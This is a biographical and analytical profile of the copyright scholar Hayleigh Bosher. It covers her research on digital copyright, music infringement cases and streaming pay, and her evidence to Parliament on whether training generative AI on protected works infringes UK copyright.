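# Hayleigh Bosher: her career and her work on copyright, music and generative AI

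## Education, academic posts and early research

Hayleigh Bosher is a Reader in Intellectual Property Law at Brunel University of London, a rank just below full professor. She specialises in copyright in the creative industries, especially music. Committees of both Houses of Parliament have questioned her about artificial intelligence because companies train generative AI systems on large collections of existing works. Rightsholders and AI developers disagree about whether UK law allows this without permission. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee sent Bosher questions on that dispute during its inquiry into AI and copyright, according to Brunel University's *Written Evidence*, and cited her answers 20 times in its March 2026 report.

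### Career

Bosher trained in performing arts before she studied law. In an interview with Adebola (2018), in *Celebrating Women in Innovation and Creativity*, she said that she took a diploma in singing, dancing, acting and scriptwriting, had doubts about making a career of it, and chose a law degree because it would leave other options open. She first studied intellectual property (rights including copyright, patents, trade marks and designs) as an elective in her final year at Bournemouth University. The university lists a first-class degree in 2012 and the Paul Turner Prize for the best individual performance in the subject. Dinusha Mendis, who taught the elective, suggested a doctorate. Bosher was in the first generation of her family to go to university and had to ask what a PhD was.

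She won a Vice-Chancellor's scholarship in September 2012 and started her doctorate at Bournemouth before the graduation ceremony for her previous degree, with Mendis as first supervisor and Martin Kretschmer as second. The title page of the thesis is dated 2016, but the text quotes a talk from July 2017 and Bournemouth files it under 2017, so the final version must be from that year or later.

Her first teaching posts were in entertainment law at NHTV Breda in the Netherlands and then, as Senior Lecturer, at Coventry University, in the order that Bournemouth University's *Hayleigh Bosher* gives. Brunel University adds the University of the Arts London and dates her arrival at Brunel to 2018. Bylines and witness lists date her promotions there:

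- **Lecturer:** her title in the publisher's biography for Bosher's *Law, Technology and Cognition*, a book that came out in November 2019.
- **Senior Lecturer:** by August 2020, when the intellectual property blog IPKat ran a notice of that book, IPKat's *Book Review*. She still had the title on 10 May 2023, in the witness list of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).
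- **Associate Dean (Professional Development and Graduate Outcomes):** by May 2023, alongside the senior lectureship, in the author biography on Readzis' page for *Developments and Directions in Intellectual Property Law* (2023).
- **Reader:** by November 2023, when she appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee as Associate Dean and Reader.

Brunel's current biography, which mentions the Lords report of 2026, gives her title as Reader and omits the deanship. Nothing published by December 2026 suggests a later change of title or employer. She also holds a British Academy fellowship on the music industry for 2024–26, sits on an expert group that advises the UK Intellectual Property Office on research, works as a legal consultant in the creative industries and advises the charity Help Musicians. Most of her ties are to one side of the argument over AI training,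 which is relevant when reading her evidence on it.

### What copyright protects

The main UK copyright statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA). It protects original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, as well as sound recordings, films and broadcasts, without registration. Copyright covers the particular way an author expresses something and leaves ideas, facts and general styles free for others to use.

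The rightsholder, often a publisher or record company rather than the creator, has several exclusive rights, two of which matter most here. The reproduction right (section 17) is the right to copy the work. The right of communication to the public (section 20) covers acts such as broadcasting the work or putting it online. Anyone who does these things without a licence infringes copyright unless an exception applies. A licence is the rightsholder's permission, usually given for a fee and on conditions.

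Copying a "substantial part" of a work is enough to infringe copyright, and courts look at the importance of the part as well as its length. Bosher's thesis, *A Framework Using the Internal and External Perspectives* (2016), discusses a 2016 case in which the High Court found infringement in an app whose users shared eight-second clips of cricket broadcasts. Each clip was a very small part of a day's cricket, but the clips showed the moments that people wanted to see.

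Copyright exceptions allow certain uses without permission, including quotation, criticism, news reporting, private study and some temporary copies that computers make automatically. The broader the exceptions, the more the public may do for free. In her thesis, Bosher treats copyright as a balance between paying creators and giving the public access to their work.

### *Law, Technology and Cognition*

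The thesis became a monograph, *Law, Technology and Cognition* (Bosher, 2019). It examines a problem in applying copyright law online, which is that a judge must first describe what happened, and there are two truthful ways to do so. Bosher took the distinction from the American law professor Orin Kerr, who set it out in 2003. The external perspective describes the hardware, the cables, the files and the copies that pass between them. The internal perspective describes what the user understands to be happening. For example, a person on a retailer's website is shopping from the internal perspective, but looking at pixels that reflect binary digits from the external one.

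Kerr argued that the choice of description can settle the case. Bosher linked this choice to how judges read statutes. She paired the external perspective with literal interpretation, and the internal perspective with purposive interpretation (reading a law according to its purpose) and often with metaphor. Technical rules are precise, but they date quickly, and engineers can gain by designing around the wording. Metaphors last longer, but they bring in old assumptions, and lawyers forget that they are using metaphors.

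She then tested the statute and the cases against this framework. On the reproduction right, she concentrated on two subsections of section 17. Subsection (2) extends copying to storing a work in any medium by electronic means, and subsection (6) extends it to copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. A computer has to make such copies in its working memory to display anything, so the two subsections, read literally, cover almost everything people do with a computer. The Court of Appeal came close to that result in *Gilham* (2009), a prosecution over chips that let games consoles play pirated games. Bosher read the judgment to mean that displaying a work on a screen can infringe copyright, even for a few seconds.

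The *Meltwater* litigation is her best example. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, sent clients links to news articles. The newspapers' licensing body argued that clients needed a licence to open them, because a browser copies each page to the screen and to a temporary store called a cache. The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed, basing their reasoning on how browsers work. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2013. It started from the reader's position, observing that nobody infringes copyright by reading a physical book. The Court of Justice of the European Union then confirmed that the exception for temporary copies covers browsing.

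One objection to Bosher's argument is that the judges reached a sensible answer through an exception already in the CDPA, without any theory of perspectives. But four courts had to consider whether people may read a web page, and the thesis shows how the uncertainty affected legal advice. Ben Allgrove, a solicitor who had acted in *Meltwater*, said in 2017 that he told clients to "give it a go, because no-one really knows".

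She found the same inconsistency in the law on communication to the public. Parliament had drafted section 20 in technical language, around "electronic transmission", yet judges who described at length how a service worked tended to decide on the simpler ground that someone had accessed a work without authorisation. In the cricket case, the judge examined each version of the app from 8.2 to 8.5.4. The European court also changed its approach. In *Svensson* (2014) it looked at the technical process of linking, and in *GS Media* (2016) it looked at what the person who posted the link knew. Bosher also concluded that the two rights had merged online, since every transmission makes copies and most copies on the internet are open to the public.

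Bosher proposed separating them again, so that courts would apply the reproduction right only to offline copying, viewed externally, and judge online activity under the communication right alone, viewed internally. Other scholars, including Brett Frischmann, had urged courts to consider both perspectives, but Bosher answered that a court would still have to choose one. According to the IPKat notice, the book uses the online/offline division in its suggestions for a UK copyright act after Brexit. The notice is weak evidence of how other scholars received the argument, because it contains more summary than criticism and appeared on a blog whose book reviews Bosher edited.

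The remedy predates the dispute over generative AI. It is in tension with her later evidence on AI governance, summarised in Brunel University's *Written evidence*, in which she treats unlicensed training as infringement. A developer that copies works to its own servers and trains a model on them communicates nothing to the public at that stage, so if the communication right alone governed online activity, much of this copying might not infringe. Her doctoral research still prepared her well for the Lords committee's questions, which included the status of temporary copies and whether a trained model stores "copies" at all.

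### Public understanding of copyright

Alongside her doctorate, Bosher began another line of research with Copyrightuser.org, a Bournemouth project that explains copyright to creators and the public. To find out what people wanted to know, she downloaded the copyright questions that members of the public had posted on Yahoo Answers, coded them and picked out the ten most common. She also kept the replies, and told Adebola that 99% of about 200 were wholly or partly wrong, though the people who posted them were confident enough to advise strangers. People who answer questions on a free website are not a representative sample of the population, and the figure includes replies that were only partly wrong. Still, in an American study that she cites in her thesis, 84% of students said they knew what copyright meant but then described it wrongly or incompletely.

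In their 2016 article "Swings and roundabouts", Bosher and Mendis examined one possible cause, the drafting of copyright statutes. They discussed how drafting affects the public's understanding of them and why people need educational materials. According to the thesis, much of the CDPA restated law from 1956, and long negotiations between interest groups made the Act longer and more complex. The thesis also cites a peer who admitted to knowing little about computers in a 1985 debate on software copyright.

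When Parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for online infringement to ten years, to match the offline maximum, Bosher called the change completely unjustified. She argued that judges had never imposed the existing maximum in the cases she had studied, and that a penalty deters only people who know they are breaking the law. She was wary of stronger copyright at this stage, and in the same interview she worried that a proposed EU right for press publishers would restrict the use of news.

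Bosher studied copyright on social media, where millions of people handle protected works every day. In 2018, she and Sevil Yesiloglu, a social media researcher at Bournemouth, published an article on image sharing on Instagram, which examined copyright infringement and the platform's terms and conditions. A further article in 2020 covered ownership, infringement and liability on social media generally.

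The Intellectual Property Office published her report on media coverage of intellectual property in 2024. She tracked how often UK news articles mentioned intellectual property and its main branches over about ten years, examined what the articles discussed, and asked whether public debate affects how rightsholders manage their rights. Kania reports in *Intellectual Property Office*, a summary for Brunel, that mentions of "intellectual property" rose over the decade, most of all in 2017–18, and dipped slightly in 2021–22. Mentions of "copyright" rose over the ten years but fell over the last five. Patents drew attention in 2013, with disputes over mobile phones, and in 2020, with the protection of COVID-19 vaccines. Mentions of "trade mark" increased between 2018 and 2021. The figures for design rights are less reliable because "design" is a common word.

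Bosher claims more broadly in the report that arguments on social media have spread to the mainstream press and led rightsholders to reconsider how they enforce their rights. Counts of news articles cannot establish this, because they show what newspapers covered but not why a company dropped a claim. Bosher called for more research into the size of the effect.

### Teaching, pro bono work and networks

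At Brunel she convenes the master's module on copyright, designs and allied rights, and teaches on the law degree and on a master's course in AI strategy. Her doctoral students work on digital copyright, music and AI, according to Brunel University's *Dr Hayleigh Bosher*. She also runs the law school's pro bono service, which offers free legal help with intellectual property. Bosher has written two book chapters on such services, one about their use in teaching and the other, with a co-author, about their importance to individuals and small businesses. She had described the need for such help in 2018, saying that creators tend to learn the rules too late, as when an inventor loses the right to a patent by talking about the invention before applying.

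Bosher joined the IPKat blog as an "InternKat" in October 2016, while still a doctoral student (*Introducing our new InternKats!*, 2016). She later became its book review editor, and in 2023 she and Eleonora Rosati edited a volume of essays for the blog's twentieth anniversary.

Her other lasting project outside the university is World Intellectual Property Women, a free network that she set up after noticing that most submissions to a publication she was editing came from men. She wanted to commission women but could not find a list of them. Organisers can search the network's directory by expertise, location and job title, so they no longer have the excuse that no female speaker was available. By spring 2018 the network had more than 200 members, from legal secretaries to judges. Bosher argued in a blog post for World Intellectual Property Day that recruitment alone would not change the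 profession, since many women who enter it leave or fail to advance. When people asked why the directory excluded men, she replied that men in the field were already visible.

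## Music copyright: the book, the court cases and the podcast

A recorded song has two main copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and lyrics), and the other covers the sound recording, which is one recorded performance of it. A singer who covers the song needs permission only for the composition, while a producer who samples a few seconds of the record usually needs permission for both.

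Songwriters are normally the first owners of the composition, and they often assign or license it to a music publisher. The record label usually owns the recording under its contract with the artist, though artists who finance and release their own records can keep the rights. Performers also have rights in their performances, which they tend to transfer to the label.

When a radio station plays a record, it pays for two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. A collecting society called PRS collects the song's share for songwriters and publishers. Another, PPL, collects the recording's share and divides it equally between the performers and the rightsholder, as Bosher explains in *The UK economics of music streaming inquiry* (2022). An on-demand service such as Spotify also pays for both copyrights, but it pays the recording's share to the label instead of PPL. The label then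 pays the artist a royalty set by contract, often only after recovering its advance. Session musicians typically receive a single fee and no royalty.

### *Copyright in the Music Industry*

Bosher wrote *Copyright in the Music Industry* (2021) for musicians, producers, performers and others who work with music but have no legal training. It starts with what copyright protects, then covers ownership, contracts, licensing and social media. Later chapters cover infringement, including sampling and bootlegs, and going to court. About 15 of the book's 239 pages, in the final part, are about AI and blockchain. A playlist at the front lists the pages that discuss each song. Bosher also sets out to correct eight myths, including that crediting the author makes copying lawful and that everyone may copy a fixed amount of a song.

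Metka Potočnik, a law lecturer at the University of Wolverhampton, reviewed the book in 2021 for the *Wolverhampton Law Journal*. She praised its clarity and practical examples, and called it an "awareness raising tool" that could not replace a detailed textbook. She also noted that the chapter on owners' rights did not explain which rights streaming involves, and that Bosher left out "360 deals", in which a label also takes a share of an artist's income from concerts and merchandise. Potočnik could not tell whether Bosher thought that parodists must ask permission, which the statute does not require, or merely should. That ambiguity is a fault in a guide for people without lawyers, because a reader could give up a lawful parody.

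The 400-page second edition came out in June 2026. In an interview with WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Bosher called it "a whole new book". It has new chapters on the UK's streaming inquiry and the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, and its last part now covers deepfakes and personality rights as well as AI. She was still writing it when the High Court ruled on AI in *Getty Images* and, a week later, a German court reached a different result in GEMA's case against OpenAI. She told WIPO that AI is probably the biggest threat to the music industry, and that musicians need to control how their work is used and be paid fairly for it.

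The first edition explained to musicians what their rights were and how to manage them. In the second, Bosher also considers whether those rights are fit for purpose and encourages readers to answer consultations or write to their MP. The new edition may reach fewer readers than she hopes because the paperback costs £79.95.

### *Skidmore v Led Zeppelin*

Most of the first edition's examples of song copying came from American courts. Claims there had multiplied after a court found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" had unlawfully copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Bosher followed the next major case, on Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", in two journal articles and a blog post, *Has Skidmore v Led Zeppelin changed US music copyright infringement rules* (2020).

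Randy Wolfe, guitarist in the Californian band Spirit, wrote an instrumental called "Taurus" in the 1960s. In 2014 Michael Skidmore, acting for Wolfe's estate, sued Led Zeppelin, claiming that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" copied it. Spirit's bass player said Led Zeppelin had heard "Taurus" when the bands toured together. In 2016 a Los Angeles jury accepted that Jimmy Page, Led Zeppelin's guitarist, had access to the piece because he owned the album it was on, but found the two songs were not substantially similar. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict in 2018 because of faulty jury instructions. In March 2020 a panel of 11 judges of the same court restored the verdict (Fortune, 2020).

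Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a claimant must own a valid copyright and prove that the defendant actually copied the work and took too much of what copyright protects. Without direct evidence of copying, the claimant can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities point to copying rather than coincidence or a common source. To decide whether the defendant took too much, the court compares the protectable elements objectively and then asks how an ordinary listener would hear the two works. Bosher noted the judges' complaint that lawyers blur the questions of copying and excessive taking by calling both "substantial similarity".

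The difference between a composition and a recording was central to the case. Wolfe had registered "Taurus" in 1967 by depositing one page of sheet music, and the law at the time did not protect recordings. The appeal judges therefore held that the copyright covered only what was on that page. They agreed with the trial judge's decision not to let Skidmore use recordings of "Taurus" as evidence of similarity, since these contained further embellishments. Bosher expected the same reasoning to help Ed Sheeran against a pending American claim that "Thinking Out Loud" copied Gaye's "Let's Get It On".

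The court also abolished the "inverse ratio rule", under which a claimant with strong proof of access needed to show less similarity. IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020) quotes the judges as writing that the rule "defies logic". They added that access means less when almost everything is available on demand. Bosher welcomed the change. In an earlier case against Katy Perry, 3.88 million YouTube views had been enough to suggest that the singer could have heard a song. Bosher was unimpressed, because people watch over five billion YouTube videos a day.

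The trial judge had told the jury that nobody owns common musical elements such as descending chromatic scales, arpeggios or short sequences of three notes. Skidmore's remaining argument was that an original combination of such elements deserves protection, but the court held that he had never properly put that case to the jury. Judge Ikuta disagreed, and warned that the ruling took away musicians' ability to protect a unique combination of common elements.

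Skidmore's lawyer, Francis Malofy, called the result a win for a multi-billion-dollar industry over creators. Bosher answered that these disputes are more like a civil war, with creators and companies on both sides, and that the decision clarified the law and might reduce the number of claims. Fortune's report supports her point about the two sides, since songwriters as well as record companies had feared a flood of lawsuits if Led Zeppelin lost. But she reported Ikuta's objection without answering it, and a rule that protects songwriters from weak claims can also cause good claims to fail.

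### The "Shape of You" case

The English dispute began in 2017, when Sami Chokri, who performs as Sami Switch, complained that Sheeran's "Shape of You" copied his 2015 song "Oh Why". He and his co-writer, Ross O'Donoghue, objected to an eight-bar section after the chorus, where Sheeran sings "Oh I" three times to the first four notes of a rising minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop. The chorus of "Oh Why" repeats its title to the same pattern, starting on a different note. PRS froze the broadcast and public performance royalties for "Shape of You" after Chokri's side notified it of the claim.

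Sheeran and his co-writers went to court in May 2018, asking for a declaration that they had not infringed copyright. Sony/ATV Music Publishing joined them as a claimant, according to the High Court of Justice's *Sheeran v Chokri* (2022), and Chokri counterclaimed. In August 2018, Bosher wrote that whether they had infringed was "not clear cut" and that similarity was only the starting point.

The English test also has two parts, which Bosher sets out in *Sheeran succeeds in 'Shape of You' music copyright infringement claim*. The court asks whether the defendant copied the earlier song, consciously or not, and then whether the copied material was a substantial part of that song. The accuser must prove copying, but if they show enough similarity and access to the earlier song, the defendant has to produce evidence that the later song has another origin.

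Before the trial, Chokri's lawyers won permission to use evidence of Sheeran's earlier settlements with other songwriters to suggest a habit of copying. At trial they called Sheeran a "magpie" who borrowed ideas and only sometimes acknowledged them. Bosher was surprised that the evidence was allowed, but she told WIPO that it ended up helping Sheeran because it showed that people settle claims for reasons other than guilt, such as the cost of going to court.

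Mr Justice Zacaroli ruled for Sheeran in April 2022, after an 11-day trial. He found that Sheeran had not heard "Oh Why", which had had limited success, and had not copied it deliberately or subconsciously. He said that putting a song online cannot prove access when people upload tens of thousands of songs every day, and that a court should weigh the extent of access and similarity together. If the earlier song is intricate and the later one very close to it, slight evidence of access may be enough, but a simple phrase built from common elements requires more. Zacaroli used this approach only to decide whether copying had happened, while a similar American rule, which the Ninth Circuit had just abolished, also lowered the standard for deciding whether the defendant had taken too much.

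Bosher explained the judgment to general readers in *Why Ed Sheeran's court victory sounds good for the music industry*. She wrote that copyright did not protect the similar elements because they were commonplace. In her more exact account for lawyers, Zacaroli agreed that no single element of the hook was original, but held that the combination was original enough to reflect its writers' creativity. Chokri lost because Sheeran had not copied him. A musician who read only the popular article could wrongly conclude that anyone may copy a hook made of common parts.

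In both pieces Bosher wrote that the outcome put the balance of copyright "back where it belongs". She expected it to discourage unsubstantiated claims and to influence negotiations over royalty shares. The cost of an 11-day trial may also discourage well-founded claims, especially from songwriters with less money than Sheeran.

### Reconsidering the tests

Bosher's chapter in the IPKat anniversary volume, *Music copyright infringement cases in US and UK* (2023), reviews a decade of disputes and suggests that the American trend may have encouraged similar claims in Britain. Her main argument is that courts need to reconsider how they apply the tests for access and substantial part, because digital technology has changed how people listen to and make music.

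Her argument about access is the stronger one. If availability were enough to prove access, a claimant could say that any songwriter had access to almost any song, and the songwriter could hardly prove otherwise. Sheeran said in court that he could not completely rule out having heard "Oh Why", and he now records his writing sessions as evidence. Zacaroli's approach achieves much of the change she wants. But little-known songwriters can rarely show how a star came across their work, so a stricter test leaves them more dependent on having written something distinctive.

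On what counts as a substantial part of a song, Bosher stresses how little room pop songwriters have. She told WIPO that there are only 12 notes and most pop songs follow a typical structure, so some will sound alike by chance. This justifies leaving scales and stock phrases free to use, but it does not settle how unusual a combination of them must be before copyright protects it, which is the question on which Ikuta dissented.

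### The streaming inquiry

In October 2020 the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee began an inquiry into the economics of music streaming. Musicians had complained that they earned little from streaming while the major labels reported record profits. The Ivors Academy, a songwriters' association that campaigned for reform, reported that eight in ten songwriters made less than £200 a year from streaming.

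Bosher sent the committee *Evidence for Economics of Music Streaming*, with five proposals:

- **Equitable remuneration:** performers would have a right to payment when people stream their recordings, whatever their contracts provide.
- **Transparency:** labels would have to give artists more information about their earnings.
- **Reversion:** copyright would return to creators after a period, as it can in the United States after 35 years.
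- **Playlists:** the Advertising Standards Authority would regulate people who earn money from compiling playlists, as it does influencers.
- **Unfair contracts:** a label could no longer defend a one-sided contract merely by showing that the artist had taken legal advice, since new artists cannot negotiate much anyway.

The first proposal was the most contested. Performers already have this right when radio stations broadcast their records, and they cannot waive it. But the CDPA excludes "making available" (letting users choose what to hear and when) from the right, so it does not cover Spotify. Bosher argued that radio and streaming both communicate music to the public and that, under international treaties, that right was meant to apply to any technology. This follows from her earlier book, in which she preferred to judge online activity by what users understand to be happening. She considered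 redefining streaming as a broadcast, but warned that a narrow technical definition would fail again when the technology changed.

Under the plan that many creators supported, PPL would collect the new payment and split it equally between artist and label. The artist's half would bypass the contract, so a label could not keep it to recover an advance, and session musicians would earn something from streams for the first time. The major labels and some independents opposed the change, arguing that streaming should remain outside the right. Bosher's evidence also presented the plan as help for songwriters. This is doubtful because the existing right belongs to performers and PPL deals with recordings, so songwriters who do not perform would need a different reform.

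The committee's July 2021 report cited her evidence and called for "a complete reset" of streaming. It recommended equitable remuneration, the return of rights after 20 years, regulation of playlists and an investigation of the major labels by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The government responded with working groups and research. In her 2022 article, Bosher concluded that copyright was succeeding at spreading music but failing to pay its creators fairly, and she saw "a real possibility" of reform.

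She gave oral evidence to the same committee at a follow-up hearing on 15 November 2022 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Economics of music streaming*, 2022). By then she was less hopeful. The working groups had published nothing, the public did not know who sat on them, and none of them dealt with pay. She asked for a minister to attend and for the government to repeat that it would legislate if the industry could not agree.

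The economist Will Page, who had worked for the Treasury and Spotify, disagreed with her at the hearing. He said the industry was growing, artists' royalty rates seemed to be rising, and the number of artists in the UK had trebled since 2009, so more people were sharing the money. Bosher replied that subscriptions were growing too, and Spotify had gained 30 million paying users in a year. Neither figure shows what a typical musician earns. Chris Cooke, who sat on the transparency group, agreed that there were no outcomes yet but expected a useful code in 2023.

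Later events went against her on legislation. The CMA reported that month that the major labels were not making significant excess profits that they could share with creators, and the government later said it had no intention of adopting equitable remuneration for streaming, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UK government confirms it has no intention to adopt 'equitable remuneration'*. Low excess profits weaken the argument that labels could easily pay more, but they do not show that labels and artists divide the existing money fairly. In July 2025 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, credited the committee with prompting voluntary industry measures, according to *New label-led measures to boost earnings for UK artists* (2025).

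Bosher told WIPO that these principles have the same aims as the EU's directive but do not go as far. The directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" pay and lets creators seek more when a work earns far more than expected. She said that the one study of its effects had found that few people used the new rights and had found no sign of the economic damage that companies had feared. Low use might mean that the rights are ineffective, or that they help creators negotiate without having to enforce them. She was working on a survey of the UK principles that would allow a comparison.

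### The British Academy fellowship

Her fellowship took this work into the culture department. The project, "The Future of the UK Music Industry: Exploring Policy and Practice", began in March 2024. Kania's *British Academy Researcher-led Innovation Fellowships 2023-24* lists both that start date and a planned end in early 2025, but Brunel University London's *Economics of music streaming* now dates the project to 2024–26. It covers music's economic and social value, investment and equal access, regulation (including streaming and AI), and exports.

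Brunel University London's publication list contains no report under the project's title. The clearest published result so far is the second edition of Bosher's book, which she says was informed by her policy work with the government. She may also have advised officials privately, but outsiders cannot judge what effect that had.

### *Whose Song Is It Anyway?*

Bosher started her podcast in January 2021 with Jules O'Riordan, an entertainment lawyer who is also the DJ Judge Jules. They had met at his legal practice while she was working on the book. Episodes came out weekly, as 40 minutes of audio or a shorter video, according to Brunel University London's *Whose song is it anyway?*. The first guest was Crispin Hunt, then chair of the Ivors Academy. The opening season also included the singer Imogen Heap and Tom Gray, who led the campaign behind the streaming inquiry. The conversations covered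 the line between inspiration and copying, and Bosher listed AI among the other topics.

Bosher hosted the podcast's third season, on women in music, without O'Riordan and recorded it at Abbey Road Studios, according to Chartable. Its guests included Naomi Pohl, general secretary of the Musicians' Union, who had given evidence to MPs on the same day as Bosher. The finale, in November 2023, was a panel at the Houses of Parliament with the musicians Brix Smith, Katie Waissel and Charlene Brown. Bosher has since announced a fourth season, filmed for YouTube.

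On WIPO's podcast, *Page Points*, Bosher said most disputes arise when several people write a song together in the studio and nobody records who owns what. She recommended a "split sheet", a written note of each contributor's share, because a collecting society cannot pay anyone until the shares are agreed and add up to 100%. She acknowledged that raising the subject is awkward, and advised musicians to make it a habit but not to interrupt the writing. She said successful artists sometimes agree the split before they enter the studio, often because an earlier song ended in an argument.

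## AI training: her evidence to Parliament and her reading of two judgments

### From the 2022 plan to the Lords hearing

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns, and it usually requires copying the material first. UK law allows this without a licence only for non-commercial research. In June 2022 the government proposed an exception allowing TDM for any purpose, which would have covered commercial AI training. By April 2023 it had dropped the plan and promised a working group to write a voluntary code, but the group never reached agreement, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026).

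Bosher appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2023, during its inquiry into AI governance. That August she argued in a two-page policy brief, *Copyright & generative AI* (Bosher, 2023), that copyright was not necessarily a barrier to AI innovation. Only 13 of the 88 responses to the government's consultation had favoured the text and data mining (TDM) exception for any purpose, and most of those came from researchers, libraries and archives. Technology firms preferred a system that let rightsholders opt in or out. An opt-out exception would still change the law, so these figures do not show that firms were content with the existing law. By 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all asking for a commercial TDM exception.

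She also argued that an any-purpose exception would probably breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only for specific purposes and only if they do not harm the copyright owner's interests. Her argument is open to dispute, since Japan and Singapore belong to the convention and have broad exceptions that cover commercial TDM.

In the brief, Bosher suggested a compromise if evidence showed that copyright was holding AI back. A limited exception would apply only where no licence was available, as an existing exception for educational institutions does. This would encourage rightsholders to offer licences, but creators would lose the power to refuse. She took a firmer position in her written evidence on AI governance, published in October 2023. According to Brunel University's summary, her view was that an exception "does not and should not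 apply" to training.

In the same evidence she said that AI-generated works should have no copyright because they do not meet the legal requirements, but that a person who uses AI as a tool could own the human part of the result. Her first point is less certain in the UK than in most countries because the CDPA has a separate provision for "computer-generated works" with no human author.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Bosher on 7 November 2023 during its inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she agreed with Dan Conway of the Publishers Association that developers who trained on protected works without licences were infringing copyright. She said that she represented neither side and that some developers did seek licences, naming Musiio, whose founder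 she had spoken to. She also pointed out that Google already paid the music industry for the song lyrics it displayed, but that its chatbot had no licence to supply them.

Baroness Harding asked Bosher how copying a work differed from reading it. She replied that a person reads a book to enjoy the story, but an AI company reproduces it to build a business, and that the reason for using a work matters more than the method. This follows the purposive approach of her thesis, but it is an imprecise account of infringement. Someone who copies a whole novel for fun can infringe copyright, and a commercial purpose matters mainly when a court decides whether an exception applies. In her 2026 evidence she made a stronger argument, based on the act of copying instead.

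She told the committee that an opt-out makes sense only if an exception already permits the copying, because copyright normally requires the user to ask first. An opt-out would also come too late for existing models, since developers cannot remove a work from the current model, only leave it out of the next one. Richard Mollet of RELX, a publishing and data company that also develops AI, was more positive. He said the EU's opt-out system worked "tolerably well", though it was harder to attach a machine-readable refusal to individual works across the internet.

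Bosher asked ministers to confirm that existing copyright law requires licences, because court cases can take decades and may settle only the dispute between the parties. She did not want a special copyright law for AI. The committee's 2024 report on language models highlighted her view that the exceptions for transient copies are narrow and do not apply to these systems, according to Brunel University of London's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee*.

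### The 2026 evidence

A new government reopened the question in December 2024 with a consultation on four options. It preferred an exception with an opt-out, which would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the rightsholder had reserved the right. Of the 10,112 responses to the online survey, 88% supported requiring licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option. People with a stake in the outcome are more likely to answer such surveys, so the figures do not measure public opinion.

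The Lords committee held its own inquiry and published Bosher's written answers on 2 March 2026, four days before its report. She and Andres Guadamuz, a Reader in Intellectual Property Law at the University of Sussex, identified the same four stages at which copyright may apply:

- **Collection:** developers copy works from websites and other sources, clean them and convert them into tokens, the small units that a model processes.
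- **Training:** developers feed this data to the model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that they capture patterns in the data.
- **Inference:** the model responds to a user's prompt. Many services also retrieve current material such as news stories at this point, which can involve further copying.
- **Output:** the user receives text, images or sound, which may reproduce a substantial part of a protected work.

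Bosher argues that the reproduction right is broad enough that it matters little how a developer makes a copy. If a company downloads a novel for a training set, it has copied the novel, even if it then converts the text into tokens and deletes the file. Guadamuz agreed that building a training set almost always involves copying, but he was slightly more cautious about whether this infringes copyright, saying that unauthorised copying for training "is capable of constituting infringement".

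The copying would still be lawful if an exception covered it. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 permits copying for text and data mining if the user has lawful access to the work and the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Bosher told the committee that the exception does not apply to AI models because of the non-commercial limit. That limit rules out commercial developers, but a university that trains a model purely for non-commercial research may be able to rely on the exception.

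Section 28A permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, have no independent economic significance and exist only to enable a lawful use. In *Meltwater*, this exception protected people who read web pages, but Bosher does not think large-scale training meets its conditions. Her argument is strongest for the collection stage, because developers assemble datasets that are valuable in themselves, while a browser's copies are a by-product of reading a page. Developers have a better case for copies that last only moments in a computer's memory during training, but they would still need permission for the stored dataset.

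Conway had made a weaker version of this argument in 2023, when he said that the exception required the original work to have no economic value. But the condition concerns the temporary copy. If it concerned the original work, nobody could use the exception to read a newspaper online.

Bosher also argued that if an existing exception covered AI training, the government would not have considered a new one. This does not follow, because governments also legislate to remove doubt. In its 2024 consultation, the government described the law as uncertain and suggested legislation to clarify it. Besides, ministers do not decide what a statute means. The same reasoning could count against her, since she had asked the government to confirm a rule she considered clear. Section 29A is better evidence for her view. Parliament created a TDM exception only for non-commercial research, which suggests that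 it thought such copying needed an exception and did not intend to give commercial users the same freedom.

### "Learning" and "memorisation"

Some technology companies and trade bodies say that a model learns from works much as a person does. Bosher called "learning", "reading" and "memorisation" misleading metaphors that people use deliberately to influence how others understand AI. She accepted that AI specialists use the words among themselves but wanted policymakers to avoid them. Guadamuz also rejected the comparison with human learning as a legal test, though he saw its appeal, since a novelist does not infringe copyright by reading other novels. He thought that the industrial scale of training made it different from human learning and that courts should apply ordinary copyright rules.

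The US Copyright Office reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It noted that people remember works imperfectly, while training involves making exact digital copies and can produce a model that creates competing works very quickly.

Bosher's objection to "memorisation" is less convincing. Policymakers who avoided the word would need another for what it describes. Guadamuz uses it for a model's capacity to retain and reproduce particular items from its training data, as distinct from learning general patterns. This can be tested, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited work in which researchers extracted near-verbatim copies of entire books from some models. That finding helps rightsholders because it is evidence that a model may contain copies.

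### The case for changing the law

Google told the committee that training a model requires a large collection of works but no particular one. Meta said that training extracts grammatical patterns and other "non-expressive data", and that no single work has a material influence on the model. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, put the contribution of any one work at "in effect, zero". He thought developers should need licences only for distinctive datasets or when protected works appear in a model's output.

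Bosher's claim about infringement does not depend on how much a book affects the model, because a developer that copies a whole book has copied a substantial part of it. But if each work is worth almost nothing to a developer, negotiating separately with every rightsholder could cost more than the licences. Collecting societies could reduce that cost by licensing many works together, and Bosher told the Lords in 2023 that such bodies can negotiate and distribute payments for creators.

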